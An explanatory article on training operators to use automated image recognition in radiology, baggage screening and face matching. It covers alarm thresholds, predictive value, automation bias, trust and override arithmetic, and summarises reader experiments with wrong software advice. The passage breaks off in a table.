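# Training operators to work with automated image recognition

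## What changes for the operator when software reads the image first

Automated image recognition uses software to find or classify things in pictures. Hospitals use it to mark possible tumours on scans, airports use it to mark possible bombs in baggage X-rays, and police forces and shops use it to find possible matches for a face. In most of these settings, a person still makes the decision or passes it on to someone else. That person, the operator, may be a radiologist, a baggage screener, an analyst who compares faces, a police officer or a shop guard.

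Operators have always needed training to read images. A screener, for example, has to learn what a detonator looks like from the side. When software reads the image first, operators must also learn how much weight to give its output. Radiologists have had some experience with this for about 30 years. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, describes the older programs as rule-based, meaning that engineers defined by hand the shape, size or texture the program was to pick out. Current programs learn such features from examples. The larger change for operators is in the order of work. They used to be the first to read every image, but now many images reach them already marked, and some never reach a person.

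### From image to score to alarm

To a computer, an image is a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel. Developers feed thousands of images, with the right answers, to a neural network, which is a very large formula with adjustable settings. A training procedure changes the settings until the outputs come close to the answers. The formula can then be applied to a new image to produce scores, usually one for each kind of finding and often tied to a particular spot in the picture. Somebody, usually the manufacturer, picks a threshold, and the software raises an alarm when a score reaches it.

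Two rates describe how well the software works. The hit rate, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of images with a target that the software flags. If 20 chest X-rays show a collapsed lung and the software flags 16 of them, the hit rate is 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of images without a target that the software flags. If it flags 7 of 100 X-rays without a collapsed lung, the false alarm rate is 7%. Medical papers usually give specificity instead, which is one minus the false alarm rate, or 93% in this example.

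Lowering the alert threshold makes a program find more cases but also flag more images. Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, ran one program at different thresholds on a year of chest X-rays from a university hospital. At the manufacturer's threshold of 0.145, the program found 46.8% of the cases of fluid around the lung in a sample of outpatients and flagged 10.6% of all outpatient images. At 0.009, it found 87.2% and flagged 44.0%. An image scoring 0.05 would be flagged at the lower threshold but not at the higher one, so operators can learn little from a score unless they know the threshold. They also cannot safely read the score as a probability.

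Designers of alarm systems usually prefer a low threshold because a missed target is worse than a needless check, though the manufacturer's setting in the Munich group's study was strict for this finding. Whoever sets the threshold chooses which errors to leave to the operator, who can rarely change the setting.

### The working arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, the software puts marks on the image. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines detection software in radiology as software that directs a clinician's attention to parts of an image that may show an abnormality. At airports the mark is usually a coloured box. CASRA, a Swiss research centre that also makes training software for screeners, surveyed ten suppliers for its *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023) and found that most products can show how confident the system is, but few do so by default. The operator has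 to decide whether the marked object is a target and still has to search the rest of the image. The timing of the marks matters because an operator who sees them from the start begins the search from them, while one who sees them only after a first reading has already formed a view.

Other software suggests a category as well as a location. The FDA gives the example of a program that marks nodules on a lung scan and gives each a probability of malignancy. Most baggage systems can label a box "knife" or "gun", though suppliers usually leave the label off in operation. According to CASRA's survey, the finer the categories, the more often the label will be wrong. An operator who sees a label has to check both that something is there and that the label is correct, since the software can be right about the first and wrong about the second. Some designs grade the alarm instead. *Human–AI Collaboration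 in Automated X-Ray Screening*, an experiment on subway security, compared a plain danger-or-safe signal with one that had four levels: "danger", "warning", "possible-safe" and "safe".

Software can also act as a second reader. Breast screening programmes in several countries have two radiologists read each mammogram, and the review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) describes two ways of adding a program to that routine. In one, the program acts as the second reader, and a second radiologist reads only the examinations on which the program and the first radiologist disagree. In a simulation on more than 280,000 examinations, this reduced second readings by radiologists by up to 87%. In the other, two radiologists read as before, and an arbitrator reviews any examination that both called normal but the program flagged. Clinics that tried this in routine practice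 found 0.7 to 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 women.

Triage software reorders the queue, for example by moving a scan with a suspected brain bleed to the top, but the radiologist still reads every scan. *Artificial Intelligence-based Software*, a textbook chapter from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, stresses that such devices only flag and prioritise scans and do not diagnose. A radiology review cites a hospital where reordering cut the average time to a report on scans with a clot in the lung from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes, and a simulation in which the longest waits could grow. If the software wrongly leaves a scan unflagged, the patient may wait behind everybody it has moved up, so the operator has to remember that a scan far down the list may still be abnormal.

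Face recognition software often produces a ranked list. It compares one photograph, such as a still from a shop camera, with every photograph in a database, scores each pair for similarity and shows the highest scorers in order. The operator then has to compare the faces of strangers, which is a separate skill, and be ready to answer that none of them is the right person, because a list of the top 20 contains 20 faces whether or not the wanted person is in the database. Systems for live use tend to show a guard or officer a single candidate with an alert, so there are no other candidates to compare.

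In the last arrangement, the software makes part of the decision. An airport can send every bag with an explosives alarm straight to a second search without asking the screener whether the alarm looks right, which prevents the screener from dismissing a true alarm by mistake. Or it can clear every bag without an alarm, so that screeners see only the rest and nobody is looking when the software misses something. In 2026 Smiths Detection, a manufacturer of baggage scanners, announced European certification for software that permits this second practice, known as alarm-only viewing. In a&s Adria's *Inside the Transformation of Airport X-Ray Screening*, a company representative says that bags without an alarm pass with no manual inspection. These descriptions come from the seller, and the EU Global Threats programme's *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (2026) reports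 that independent verification of suppliers' claims has been difficult.

### Ten thousand bags

When the software raises an alarm, the operator wants to know how likely it is to be right. This probability, called the predictive value of an alarm, depends on how common targets are as well as on the software's hit rate and false alarm rate.

Suppose that 10,000 bags go through a checkpoint and 10 contain explosives. The detector has a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 7%, the values that Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) used to imitate working equipment in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*. It flags 7 or 8 of the 10 dangerous bags and about 700 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Of the roughly 707 alarms, about one in 94 is correct, a predictive value of close to 1%. The other two or three dangerous bags go through without an alarm, among some 9,300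 unflagged bags.

In general, if *p* is the share of images with a target, *H* the hit rate and *F* the false alarm rate, then

predictive value = *pH* / (*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

If 300 bags were dangerous instead of 10, the same detector's predictive value would rise to about 25%. With only 10 dangerous bags, most alarms would be false even with a more sensitive detector. Huegli and colleagues give hit rates of 75–90% and false alarm rates of 6–20% for this class of equipment. At the top of both ranges, the detector would find 9 of the 10 bombs and raise almost 2,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 220 would be right.

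Medical alarms are more often correct than bomb alarms because disease is more common than bombs, but many are still false. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis, estimates that 40–50% of alarms for brain bleeds are false among unselected emergency patients. In *A multiview video–text model detects obstructive coronary stenosis*, 7.7% of cases had a narrowing in the left main coronary artery. Lowering the alarm threshold raised the share of these narrowings detected from 51% to 87% but cut the share of alarms that were correct from 68% to 32%.

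*Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many airports allow at most 15 seconds for each image. A screener who spent the full 15 seconds on each of the 10,000 bags would see an alarm every three or four minutes, but a true alarm only about once in five and a half hours of viewing. Long runs of false alarms tend to make people dismiss true ones as well. The screener must still treat each alarm as possibly real and keep searching the bags without an alarm, of which only one in about 3,700 holds a bomb.

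Real bombs are far rarer than 10 in 10,000. Airports therefore project stored pictures of weapons into the X-rays of real bags, which raises the share of images with a prohibited article to about 2–4%. Experiments use an even higher share. In the 2025 study by Huegli and colleagues, 12% of the images contained a bomb, and 48 of the detector's 80 alarms were right. A screener who learned from such a set would expect 60% of alarms to be right, but only 1% of the same detector's alarms would be right at the imagined checkpoint.

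### Terms for what the operator does

Some further terms describe the operator's response to the output and the training that prepares for it.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miscue | An alarm at the wrong place in an image that does contain a target elsewhere | The box surrounds a harmless jar; a knife lies at the other end of the bag |
| Compliance | The share of alarms on which the operator responds as if a target were present | A screener sends 40 of 100 alarmed bags to search: 40% |
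| Reliance | The share of unalarmed images on which the operator responds as if no target were present | The screener clears 95 of 100 unalarmed bags: 95% |
| Automation bias | Using the output in place of one's own examination, so that its errors become one's own | A radiologist glances at the marks and signs the report |
| Omission error | Missing something because the software did not flag it | An unmarked tumour goes unreported |
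| Commission error | Acting on a flag or suggestion that is wrong | A guard stops the wrong customer after a face alert |
| Override | A decision that goes against the output | A radiologist dismisses a mark on an old scar |
| Calibrated use | Following the software where it tends to be right and departing from it where it tends to be wrong | A reader trusts it on large nodules and checks small ones near the ribs |
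| Unaided skill | How well the operator performs with the software switched off | A screener's hit rate during an outage |
| Deskilling | A loss of unaided skill after working with the software | That hit rate is lower than it was before the airport bought the system |
| Onboarding | Training before first use that shows where a particular system succeeds and fails | New users study 50 cases, including typical misses |
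| AI literacy | General knowledge of how such systems work, what they can do and where they fail | An officer knows that a similarity score is no proof of identity |

Compliance and reliance are counts, and a high value of either is not necessarily good. At the imaginary checkpoint, an operator who complied with every alarm would send 700 harmless bags to search. Comparing compliance with true alarms and compliance with false ones is more useful, because an operator who complies more often with true alarms is telling the two apart.

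Omission errors are hard to count accurately. In their 2022 experiment, Huegli and colleagues recorded an omission error whenever a screener passed a bomb that had triggered no alarm. But the same screener would have missed some of those bombs without the software. Only a comparison with unaided performance can separate those misses from the ones caused by relying on the software.

### What the operator must be able to do

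Operators first need to be able to read the image unaided, because most of the other skills draw on this one. An operator who cannot recognise a bomb in an X-ray cannot tell whether an alarm is true or false, and can only obey or ignore it.

Interpreting a score takes different knowledge from reading an image. The operator needs to know whether the score applies to one spot or the whole image, where the threshold for a flag is set, and how common the target is among the people or bags being scanned. A flag for a brain bleed is more likely to be correct in a trauma unit than in a clinic where hardly anyone has one.

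To judge an alarm, the operator looks at what set it off and decides whether there is a harmless explanation. Operators can learn the typical causes of false alarms. CASRA's survey of suppliers lists dense objects, which can trigger an alarm with no threat present, and long pointed objects such as metal bag supports, which the software can mistake for knives. Explaining the alarm is not enough, because an image that triggers a false alarm for explosives can also contain a real knife. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 34* (2025) advises screeners to inspect the whole image after any alarm.

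When the software raises no alarm, the operator still has to search the image, and search hardest for what the software is weak at detecting. In baggage, that means objects that lie under others or at an unusual angle, and objects that are rare in training images, such as separate gun parts. This search matters in medicine too. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports a pooled hit rate of 73.3%, which leaves about one cancer in four unflagged at the thresholds the studies chose. With alarm-only viewing, operators no longer do this search, so they lose the practice that maintains the skill.

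An operator can override the software by dismissing an alarm or by reporting a target that the software did not flag. Good reasons to override it often come from outside the image. A radiologist may know that the patient had surgery at the flagged spot, and a police officer may know that the man the software matched to an image was in custody on the day it was taken. The operator also needs the authority and time to act on such knowledge, which training cannot provide.

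The remaining skill is to notice and report when the software itself seems to be at fault. A change in the pattern of flags may be a sign of this, but a single wrong flag is not, because every threshold produces some. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* found that one threshold flagged 5.0% of cases from one manufacturer's machines and 23.5% from another's. It also found that, of 16 cancers that radiologists had found but the software would not have flagged, 12 came from the first manufacturer's machines. A radiologist who worked only with those machines would have seen few flags and few disagreements with their own readings. Finding such a fault requires someone to collect reports and compare sites, so operators need to know what to write down (the image, the output, their own reading) and whom to send it to.

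## What human-factors theory says operators must learn

Operators in chemical plants and aircraft cockpits were supervising automatic systems long before today's image recognition existed. Their difficulties became a central subject of human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Most of the evidence for the resulting theories comes from control panels and flight simulators, so the theories need some adjustment before they apply to radiologists or baggage screeners. They still make fairly definite predictions about what these operators will find hard, and simple arithmetic can extend some of those predictions.

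### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined what happens to plant operators when a computer takes over routine control. Engineers automate the parts of the job they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which is usually watching the computer and taking over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

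Taking over from a computer requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator who has spent years watching the computer may no longer be skilled at controlling the process. Operators also take over when the process is already behaving oddly, which requires more skill than usual. According to Bainbridge, people develop a working knowledge of a process only by using it and seeing the results, and those who learn it in a classroom without practical exercises will neither understand nor remember much of it. She worried that the automated plants of her day depended on operators who had learned the job by controlling the process manually, and that the next generation would not have that experience.

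Research on vigilance has shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on something for more than about half an hour if very little happens, which makes it hard for operators to monitor a computer. Operators must also check the work of a computer that was installed because it does the job better than they do, so Bainbridge thought they could at best judge whether its decisions looked acceptable overall.

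Bainbridge's description of plant operators fits some ways of working with image recognition better than others. A screener who sees a box drawn on an X-ray still has the whole image and can do the whole task, unlike a plant operator watching a computer. Alarm-only viewing is closer to Bainbridge's plant because screeners get no practice on unflagged bags. Even operators who read every image often lack feedback, which Bainbridge also considered necessary, since a screener who passes a bag containing a knife will probably never find out.

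Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, giving them practice on a simulator. Because a simulator cannot reproduce unforeseen faults, she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She found it odd to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the point to the field's own remedies, arguing that training and procedures often treat variation in how people work as a liability, yet few of them would succeed if people did not adapt. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training, because the work itself provides so little practice. Her paper supports its argument with earlier studies of plant operators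 but does not test these remedies.

### Trust that fits the software

Bainbridge explained why operators lose the ability to check a system. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on a related problem, why people use automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied too much on an automated navigation system. After it malfunctioned, they let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, however, rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

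Lee and See define trust as the attitude that someone or something will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They describe three aspects of how well trust fits a system. Calibration is the match between the level of trust and the system's actual capability. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or situation or to the system as a whole. A screener whose trust in a detector is right on average might still do badly because they trust it equally to recognize a laptop and a gun in pieces. Telling the screener the detector's overall accuracy would not correct this.

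Operators can base their trust on what the system has done so far, how it works, or what its designers built it for. Knowing the purpose matters because it tells operators what the system can't detect. An explosives detector does not respond to knives, and a screener who doesn't know this may take the lack of an alarm to mean the whole bag is safe.

The review also reports that trust falls after a fault and recovers only gradually. A small fault with unpredictable effects damages trust more than a large constant one, and people will keep using faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. Those who expect perfection may abandon a system once they see it fail. These findings favour showing operators the typical failures before they first use a system. They also suggest a problem with learning on the job, because trust depends on what operators can observe, and screeners in alarm-only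 viewing see plenty of false alarms but never a miss.

Changing operators' trust does not necessarily change their decisions. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, and time pressure, workload and self-confidence can override its effect on behaviour. Huegli and colleagues describe the findings on how trust relates to compliance and reliance as inconsistent. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See discuss, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected more automation failures (53.4%) than people who scored low (18.7%). A course that improves answers on a trust questionnaire may therefore leave operators' use of the software unchanged.

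### Can training prevent automation bias?

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review that brought together research on complacency and automation bias, makes the best-known pessimistic claim about training. Complacency means checking automation less than the situation requires, and it appears when other tasks compete for people's attention. Automation bias leads to both omission and commission errors when an aid is imperfect. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues later separated the two by comparing wrong advice with missing advice when the aid first failed after a long run of correct operation.

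The evidence on complacency is fairly consistent. Lee and See describe experiments in which people who monitored a reliable system while doing other tasks often failed to notice when it went wrong, but those who only monitored it noticed almost every failure. Researchers got the same result when they repeated the multitask experiment with experienced pilots and with rarer faults, so experience alone does not seem to protect people from complacency.

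Parasuraman and Manzey wrote that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Read literally, that claim would still hold if training halved the number of errors. The evidence on training was also more mixed than the claim suggests. In an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues published in 2000, students flew simulated missions alone or in pairs, and some of them first learned about automation bias and the errors it causes. This training reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

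That experiment tested explanation and warning. It did not test long practice with feedback, teaching people which kinds of case a particular aid gets wrong, or improving their image reading. Participants in the simulated cockpit could check the aid by looking at another instrument, so their main obstacle was remembering to look, whereas a radiologist must also recognise the tumour.

Some evidence suggests that more specific training can work. Lee and See cite a study by Anthony Masalonis in which training gave air traffic controllers more appropriate trust in decision aids whose reliability varied with the situation. They also describe an experiment in which participants took a monitoring task back from the automation for 10 minutes and afterwards detected substantially more automation failures. This is close to Bainbridge's suggestion of a short period of manual work. Neither study involved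 images, but both suggest that the 2010 claim is too broad if "training" covers everything an organisation might do. Practice might at least make checking quicker, while a warning gives an operator no extra time or attention.

### Two standards of evidence

Researchers use signal detection theory to define good use of an alarm. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signal Detection Theory*, the accuracy of a decision depends on how well the evidence separates the two possibilities and on the person's criterion, which is how much evidence they demand before answering yes. An operator's criterion should change when software reads the image first.

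Take the detector from the imagined checkpoint, with a hit rate *H* of 75% and a false alarm rate *F* of 7%. Its output multiplies the odds that a bag contains a bomb:

after an alarm, by *H* / *F* = 0.75 / 0.07 ≈ 10.7

after silence, by (1 − *H*) / (1 − *F*) = 0.25 / 0.93 ≈ 0.27

With 10 bombs in 10,000 bags, the odds that a bag contains a bomb start at 1 to 999. Applying these factors to those odds gives the chances already worked out for flagged and unflagged bags.

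Suppose an airport wants screeners to open a bag whenever the chance of a bomb is at least 1 in 1,000. Without software, a screener should open any bag if what they see is at least as likely in a dangerous bag as in a harmless one. If the software raises an alarm, they should open the bag unless what they see is more than 10.7 times as likely in a harmless bag. If the software raises no alarm, they should open it only if what they see is at least 3.7 times as likely in a dangerous bag. The ideal operator therefore uses two standards, which differ by a factor of about 40. Robinson and Sorkin described this approach in 1985 as the contingent criterion model.

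Operators seem to move their criterion in the direction the aid indicates, but less than they should, according to the summary of earlier research in *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022). The table shows how much this harms the performance of an imaginary screener who, without help, finds 84% of bombs and opens 16% of harmless bags. The calculation assumes bell-shaped distributions of evidence and a detector whose errors are unrelated to the screener's.

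| How the screener uses the detector | Bombs found, out of 10 | Harmless bags opened, out of 9,990 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 8.4 | about 1,590 |
| Obeys it | 7.5 | about 700 |
| Shifts the standard half as far as is ideal | 9.0 | about 1,090 |
| Shifts the standard the full distance | 9.0 | about 850 |

Used well, the detector helps the screener find more bombs with fewer searches. A screener who moves the standard only half as far finds almost as many bombs but makes about 240 more needless searches. In this example, teaching screeners to use the exact standards would mostly save time.

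Real performance may be worse than that. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, McCarley (2020) gave people a fairly accurate aid that also showed how certain it was, then compared their results with the predictions of several models of how two judgements might be combined. People using the aid performed close to the predictions of the least efficient models, and considerably worse than pairs of people working together. McCarley took this as a sign that people underused the aid. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* likewise starts from the finding that operators with decision aids often fall short of the statistical ideal.

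This finding is hard to reconcile with automation bias. An operator who shifts the standard too little gives too little weight to the absence of a flag, and so should catch more of the unflagged targets than the ideal operator would, whereas automation bias predicts fewer. The two lines of research probably concern different failures. An operator who judges one image at a time, with nothing else to do, gathers the evidence but weighs it badly. One who has other work to do may never gather it, because they stop searching early when the software flags nothing. Lessons about odds might help the first operator, but the second needs a search routine that continues even when the software finds nothing.

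### Frequent false alarms and rare targets

After many false alarms, people may start to disregard alarms, and in extreme cases they ignore them altogether. Shlomo Breznitz named this the "cry-wolf effect" in a 1983 book, and Huegli and colleagues list studies that have found it in many kinds of task.

Dismissing some alarms is reasonable, since nearly every alarm at a real checkpoint is false, but it becomes harmful when screeners dismiss true alarms too. This happens more with difficult images because, according to Huegli and colleagues, operators who cannot tell whether an alarm is true have only the alarm system's past record to go by. When the target is easy to recognise, they can check the alarm against the image. If that explanation is right, training operators to read images better should weaken the cry-wolf effect, even if the number of false alarms stays the same.

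Operators can miss rare targets because of the limits on vigilance that Bainbridge described. They can also miss them because they require too much evidence before reporting one, even if their eyesight and attention are perfect. Suppose the screener from the table tries to make as few mistakes as possible, counting a missed bomb and a needless search as equally bad. If half the bags held bombs, the screener would miss 16% of them. If only 2% did, the same screener with the same skill would make the fewest mistakes by missing about 83% of the bombs. To avoid this, screeners need to know how much worse a miss is than a needless search, as well as how rare bombs are.

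Good software adds a complication because its misses are rare too. According to Huegli and colleagues, omission errors occur mainly with systems that have high hit rates, because operators have little experience of the software missing anything. Raising the detector's hit rate from 75% to 90% would leave one bomb unflagged in 10,000 bags instead of two or three, and give screeners even less reason to expect a miss.

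One common answer is to add targets artificially, as airports do when they project pictures of weapons into real X-rays. Bainbridge warned against doing the same with computer failures, because operators would stop trusting the system. Trainers may be able to avoid this by keeping practice on the software's failures in separate sessions and telling trainees the real failure rate. Lee and See found that people tolerate faults they know about, which gives some reason to think this could work, but the finding comes from other kinds of automation.

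### The arithmetic of overriding

Knowing that software makes mistakes does not tell an operator when to disagree with it. Suppose that the task is a two-way choice, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or not. The software is right 90% of the time and the operator 80%, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 images:

- both are right on 720 and both are wrong on 20;
- the software is right and the operator wrong on 180;
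- the operator is right and the software wrong on 80.

The operator and the system disagree on 260 images, and the operator is right on 80 of these, or about 31%. An operator who always keeps their own answer gets 800 images right, while one who always accepts the system's answer gets 900. An operator who always knew when to overrule the system would get 980.

Overriding the software helps only if the operator corrects more errors than they introduce. With these numbers, they must be more than 2.25 times (180 divided by 80) as likely to override the software when it is wrong as when it is right. An operator who overrides 60 of the 80 wrong answers and 45 of the 180 right ones ends up with 915 correct answers. One who overrides only 40 of the 80 wrong answers, with the same 45 mistakes, ends up with 895, fewer than the 900 they would get by agreeing every time.

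Better software makes this harder. If the software is right 95% of the time, the operator is right in only about 17% of disagreements. Shared weaknesses also make it harder, since a faint tumour may be difficult for both the operator and the software. If both are wrong on 60 images instead of 20, the share of disagreements in which the operator is right falls to about 22%, and the best possible score drops from 980 to 940.

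Knowing where the software's errors lie can change the result. Imagine that the software is right on 97.5% of 800 ordinary images and on only 60% of 200 unusual ones. It is still right on 900 altogether, and an operator who is right 80% of the time on both kinds is still right in 80 of 260 disagreements. But the operator is now right in 73% of the disagreements on unusual images and only 9% of those on ordinary ones. If they follow the software on ordinary images and their own judgement on unusual ones, they get 940 right. The improvement comes from learning about this particular program rather than from reading images better, and it is an example of the specific trust that Lee and See describe.

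The benefit still depends on the operator's unaided skill. If the operator's own accuracy fell to 70%, the same rule would give 920 correct answers, and at 60% it would do no better than always agreeing with the system.

### What training would have to change

These examples suggest that a general warning to stay critical is a poor basis for training. Operators need to know which images their software handles badly, and enough practice on those images to recognise them during ordinary work. Somebody must first collect the software's errors and sort them into types that a person can tell apart by sight. There may be little to teach if the errors have nothing visible in common.

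Practice also has to preserve operators' ability to read images themselves and their habit of searching when the software flags nothing. This suggests including some unaided work with feedback, as Bainbridge proposed, and practice sets in which the software misses targets as well as raising false alarms. Because such sets contain far more targets than real work does, trainees should also learn how often targets appear in real work and how the organisation weighs a miss against an unnecessary check.

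Some obstacles lie outside training. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) points out that operators may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right. In the example above, an operator who overrode the system in every disagreement would be wrong more than two times in three. If managers question each override but never ask about errors the operator let through, it is safer for the operator to agree with the system, whatever the course taught.

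Theory can give the break-even point for overriding, but it cannot show whether people can learn to reach it, how much practice they need, how long the effect lasts or how much the errors of people and software really overlap. Trials have to measure these things, and they need to count both correct and mistaken overrides. Suppose that before training, an operator corrects 40 of the software's 80 correctable errors and wrongly overturns 18 of its correct answers, which raises the number of correct answers from 900 to 922. A course then makes the operator more suspicious, and they correct 60 errors but overturn 54 correct answers. A trial that included only images where the software was wrong would record a clear success, even though the total has fallen to 906.

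## Experiments in which medical readers receive wrong advice

The simplest way to find out whether clinicians catch the software's errors is to have them read cases with software that is wrong on some of them. Researchers use cases whose diagnosis they know, for example from a biopsy or several years of follow-up. Some teams run a real program and choose cases on which it failed. Others make up or alter the output and tell the readers that it comes from a working product. The first method gives more realistic errors, but the second lets researchers decide which cases the software gets wrong.

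In the stronger version of the design, each clinician reads every case with and without the software, several weeks apart so that memory of the cases fades. The difference between the two readings estimates the effect of the advice. In a weaker version, clinicians have the software for every case, and the researchers compare performance on cases with right advice to performance on cases with wrong advice. This difference tends to be larger, because right advice can improve performance while wrong advice worsens it.

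### Cancers without a mark

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) used the stronger design in *Automation bias in action*. Their 10 readers worked in the British NHS Breast Screening Programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. They assessed 60 mammograms without help from software and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial program that marked any region scoring at least 10 on a scale from 0 to 100. An eye tracker recorded where they looked. The set included 14 cancers that the program had missed and 14 women without cancer whom it had flagged.

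On the 14 cancers the program missed, the readers' median hit rate fell from 71% without the program to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to five or six. On the 14 false alarms, their median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, or from three women correctly cleared to five or six. Automation bias would have the opposite effect, since a reader who accepts false alarms should clear fewer women.

*Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, AuntMinnie's account of the team's full paper in *Radiology*, gives an example that suggests a possible reason. The program put three marks on a normal mammogram, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious on it without the program, but only two did with it. Perhaps the low scores reassured them, or they gave up a suspicion because the program had left that spot unmarked. They may also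 have become more reluctant to recall anybody in the second round, which would both lower the hit rate and raise specificity. Since every reader did the unaided round first, the experiment cannot fully separate the program's effect from other changes between the rounds.

Part of the fall in the hit rate may even result from using the program sensibly. A reader who applies the two standards of evidence described earlier will miss more of the cancers that the software missed. Suppose that 60 of 10,000 women have cancer and the program misses 16 of them, in line with the pooled hit rate of 73.3% for mammography software. If the readers' hit rate on those 16 falls by 32 percentage points, they miss about five more cancers. To make up for these, they would have to find about 12 percentage points more of the 44 cancers that the program does mark.

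Readers' gaze changed less than their hit rates. On cancers the program had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with the program and 0.47 without it. On its false alarms, the pauses lasted 0.54 seconds with the program and 0.56 without it. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that readers' gaze did not change when the program was right. Over a 30-second reading, the difference on cancers the program had missed comes to about one pause, which seems too little to explain how many more cancers readers missed. Some readers may not have looked at the tumour, but others may have looked straight at it without reporting it, an error that a search routine would not prevent.

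Another eye-tracking experiment, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tested 12 radiologists on 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. They were more accurate overall with the software. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) gives hit rates of 81.7% without the software and 87.2% with it, and specificity of 89% and 91.1%, and describes both pairs as comparable. With the software, the radiologists spent more time looking at the tumours (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4) and less on the rest of the breast. This is efficient when the mark is in the right place, but it leaves less time to find an unmarked tumour elsewhere.

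Taib and colleagues conclude that developers should set thresholds to avoid misses, since readers can dismiss false alarms. They also want no increase in the number of marks, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 with four or more. These recommendations conflict unless the program itself improves, because leaving fewer cancers unmarked would mean more marks and longer readings.

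### False alarms and the follow-up they cause

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested only false alarms. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the wall of an artery, on 20 brain scans. A commercial program had raised at least one false alarm on ten of the scans and only correct alarms on the other ten. In each of two sessions, the readers saw the program's marks for only half of the scans, so practice between sessions is less likely to explain the results than in the mammography experiment.

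The three trainees in the group reacted strongly to the false marks. In their 30 ratings of falsely flagged spots, they chose "certainly" free of an aneurysm 19 times without the marks and only seven times with them. They also recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times with the marks, compared with nine times without. A reader should become somewhat more suspicious after an alarm, and "likely not present", the next step on the scale, is still a correct answer. But the additional scans are a burden on patients who have nothing wrong with them.

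The program's correct alarms helped the same trainees a great deal. Their hit rate rose from 69% to 100%, or from 25 to all 36 of their combined chances to find an aneurysm. On the test set, they therefore found 11 more aneurysms and requested 12 more needless MRI scans. That trade-off is less favorable at the real frequency of aneurysms. Kim and colleagues put the prevalence at 2% and use a hit rate of 91.2% and a specificity of 83.5% for software of this type. Among 1,000 patients, such a program would raise about 18 true alarms and 162 false ones, so roughly one alarm in ten would be right. (The figure of 11.3% in their paper is the ratio of true alarms to false ones.) Trainees who reacted as they did in the experiment would find about six more aneurysms and request about 65 more MRI scans.

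An experiment with chest X-rays exposed the same radiologists to both misses and false alarms. They decided whether each of 90 patients, half of whom had lung cancer, needed a CT scan. The researchers invented the software's results and deliberately made 12 of them wrong. In one condition, the only output was the word "normal" or "abnormal", which the radiologists believed would stay in the patient's file. When the software labelled a cancer "normal", the five radiologists in the analysis missed 33.0% of these cancers, compared with 2.7% without software. When it labelled a patient without cancer "abnormal", they asked for a CT scan 86.0% of the time, compared with 51.4% without software, so false alarms misled them about as much as misses did.

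The displays may explain some of the difference from the mammography result. A low score gives the reader a reason to discount a mark, while the word "abnormal" gives no such reason. The decisions also differed, since asking for a CT scan "to be safe" has no consequences in an experiment.

Overall, the misses still look harder for experienced readers to catch. Somebody who knows the anatomy can check a falsely marked spot in seconds, but has to search the whole image to find something the program missed. Several of the radiologists in the aneurysm experiment said they trusted that the manufacturer had tuned the program for a high hit rate, and they worried little about aneurysms it might miss. Kim and colleagues did not test such misses, but they suspect that readers with this attitude would overlook more of them.

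### How far experience protects

In an earlier, much-cited experiment, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that a new program was suggesting the category. The suggestions were right for all of the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The table shows the results beside those for false alarms in the aneurysm experiment.

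| Experiment and measure | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: correct category when the suggestion was right | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: correct category when the suggestion was wrong | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Kim and colleagues: falsely flagged spots rated "certainly" clear, without marks | 63.3% | 60.0% | 63.3% |
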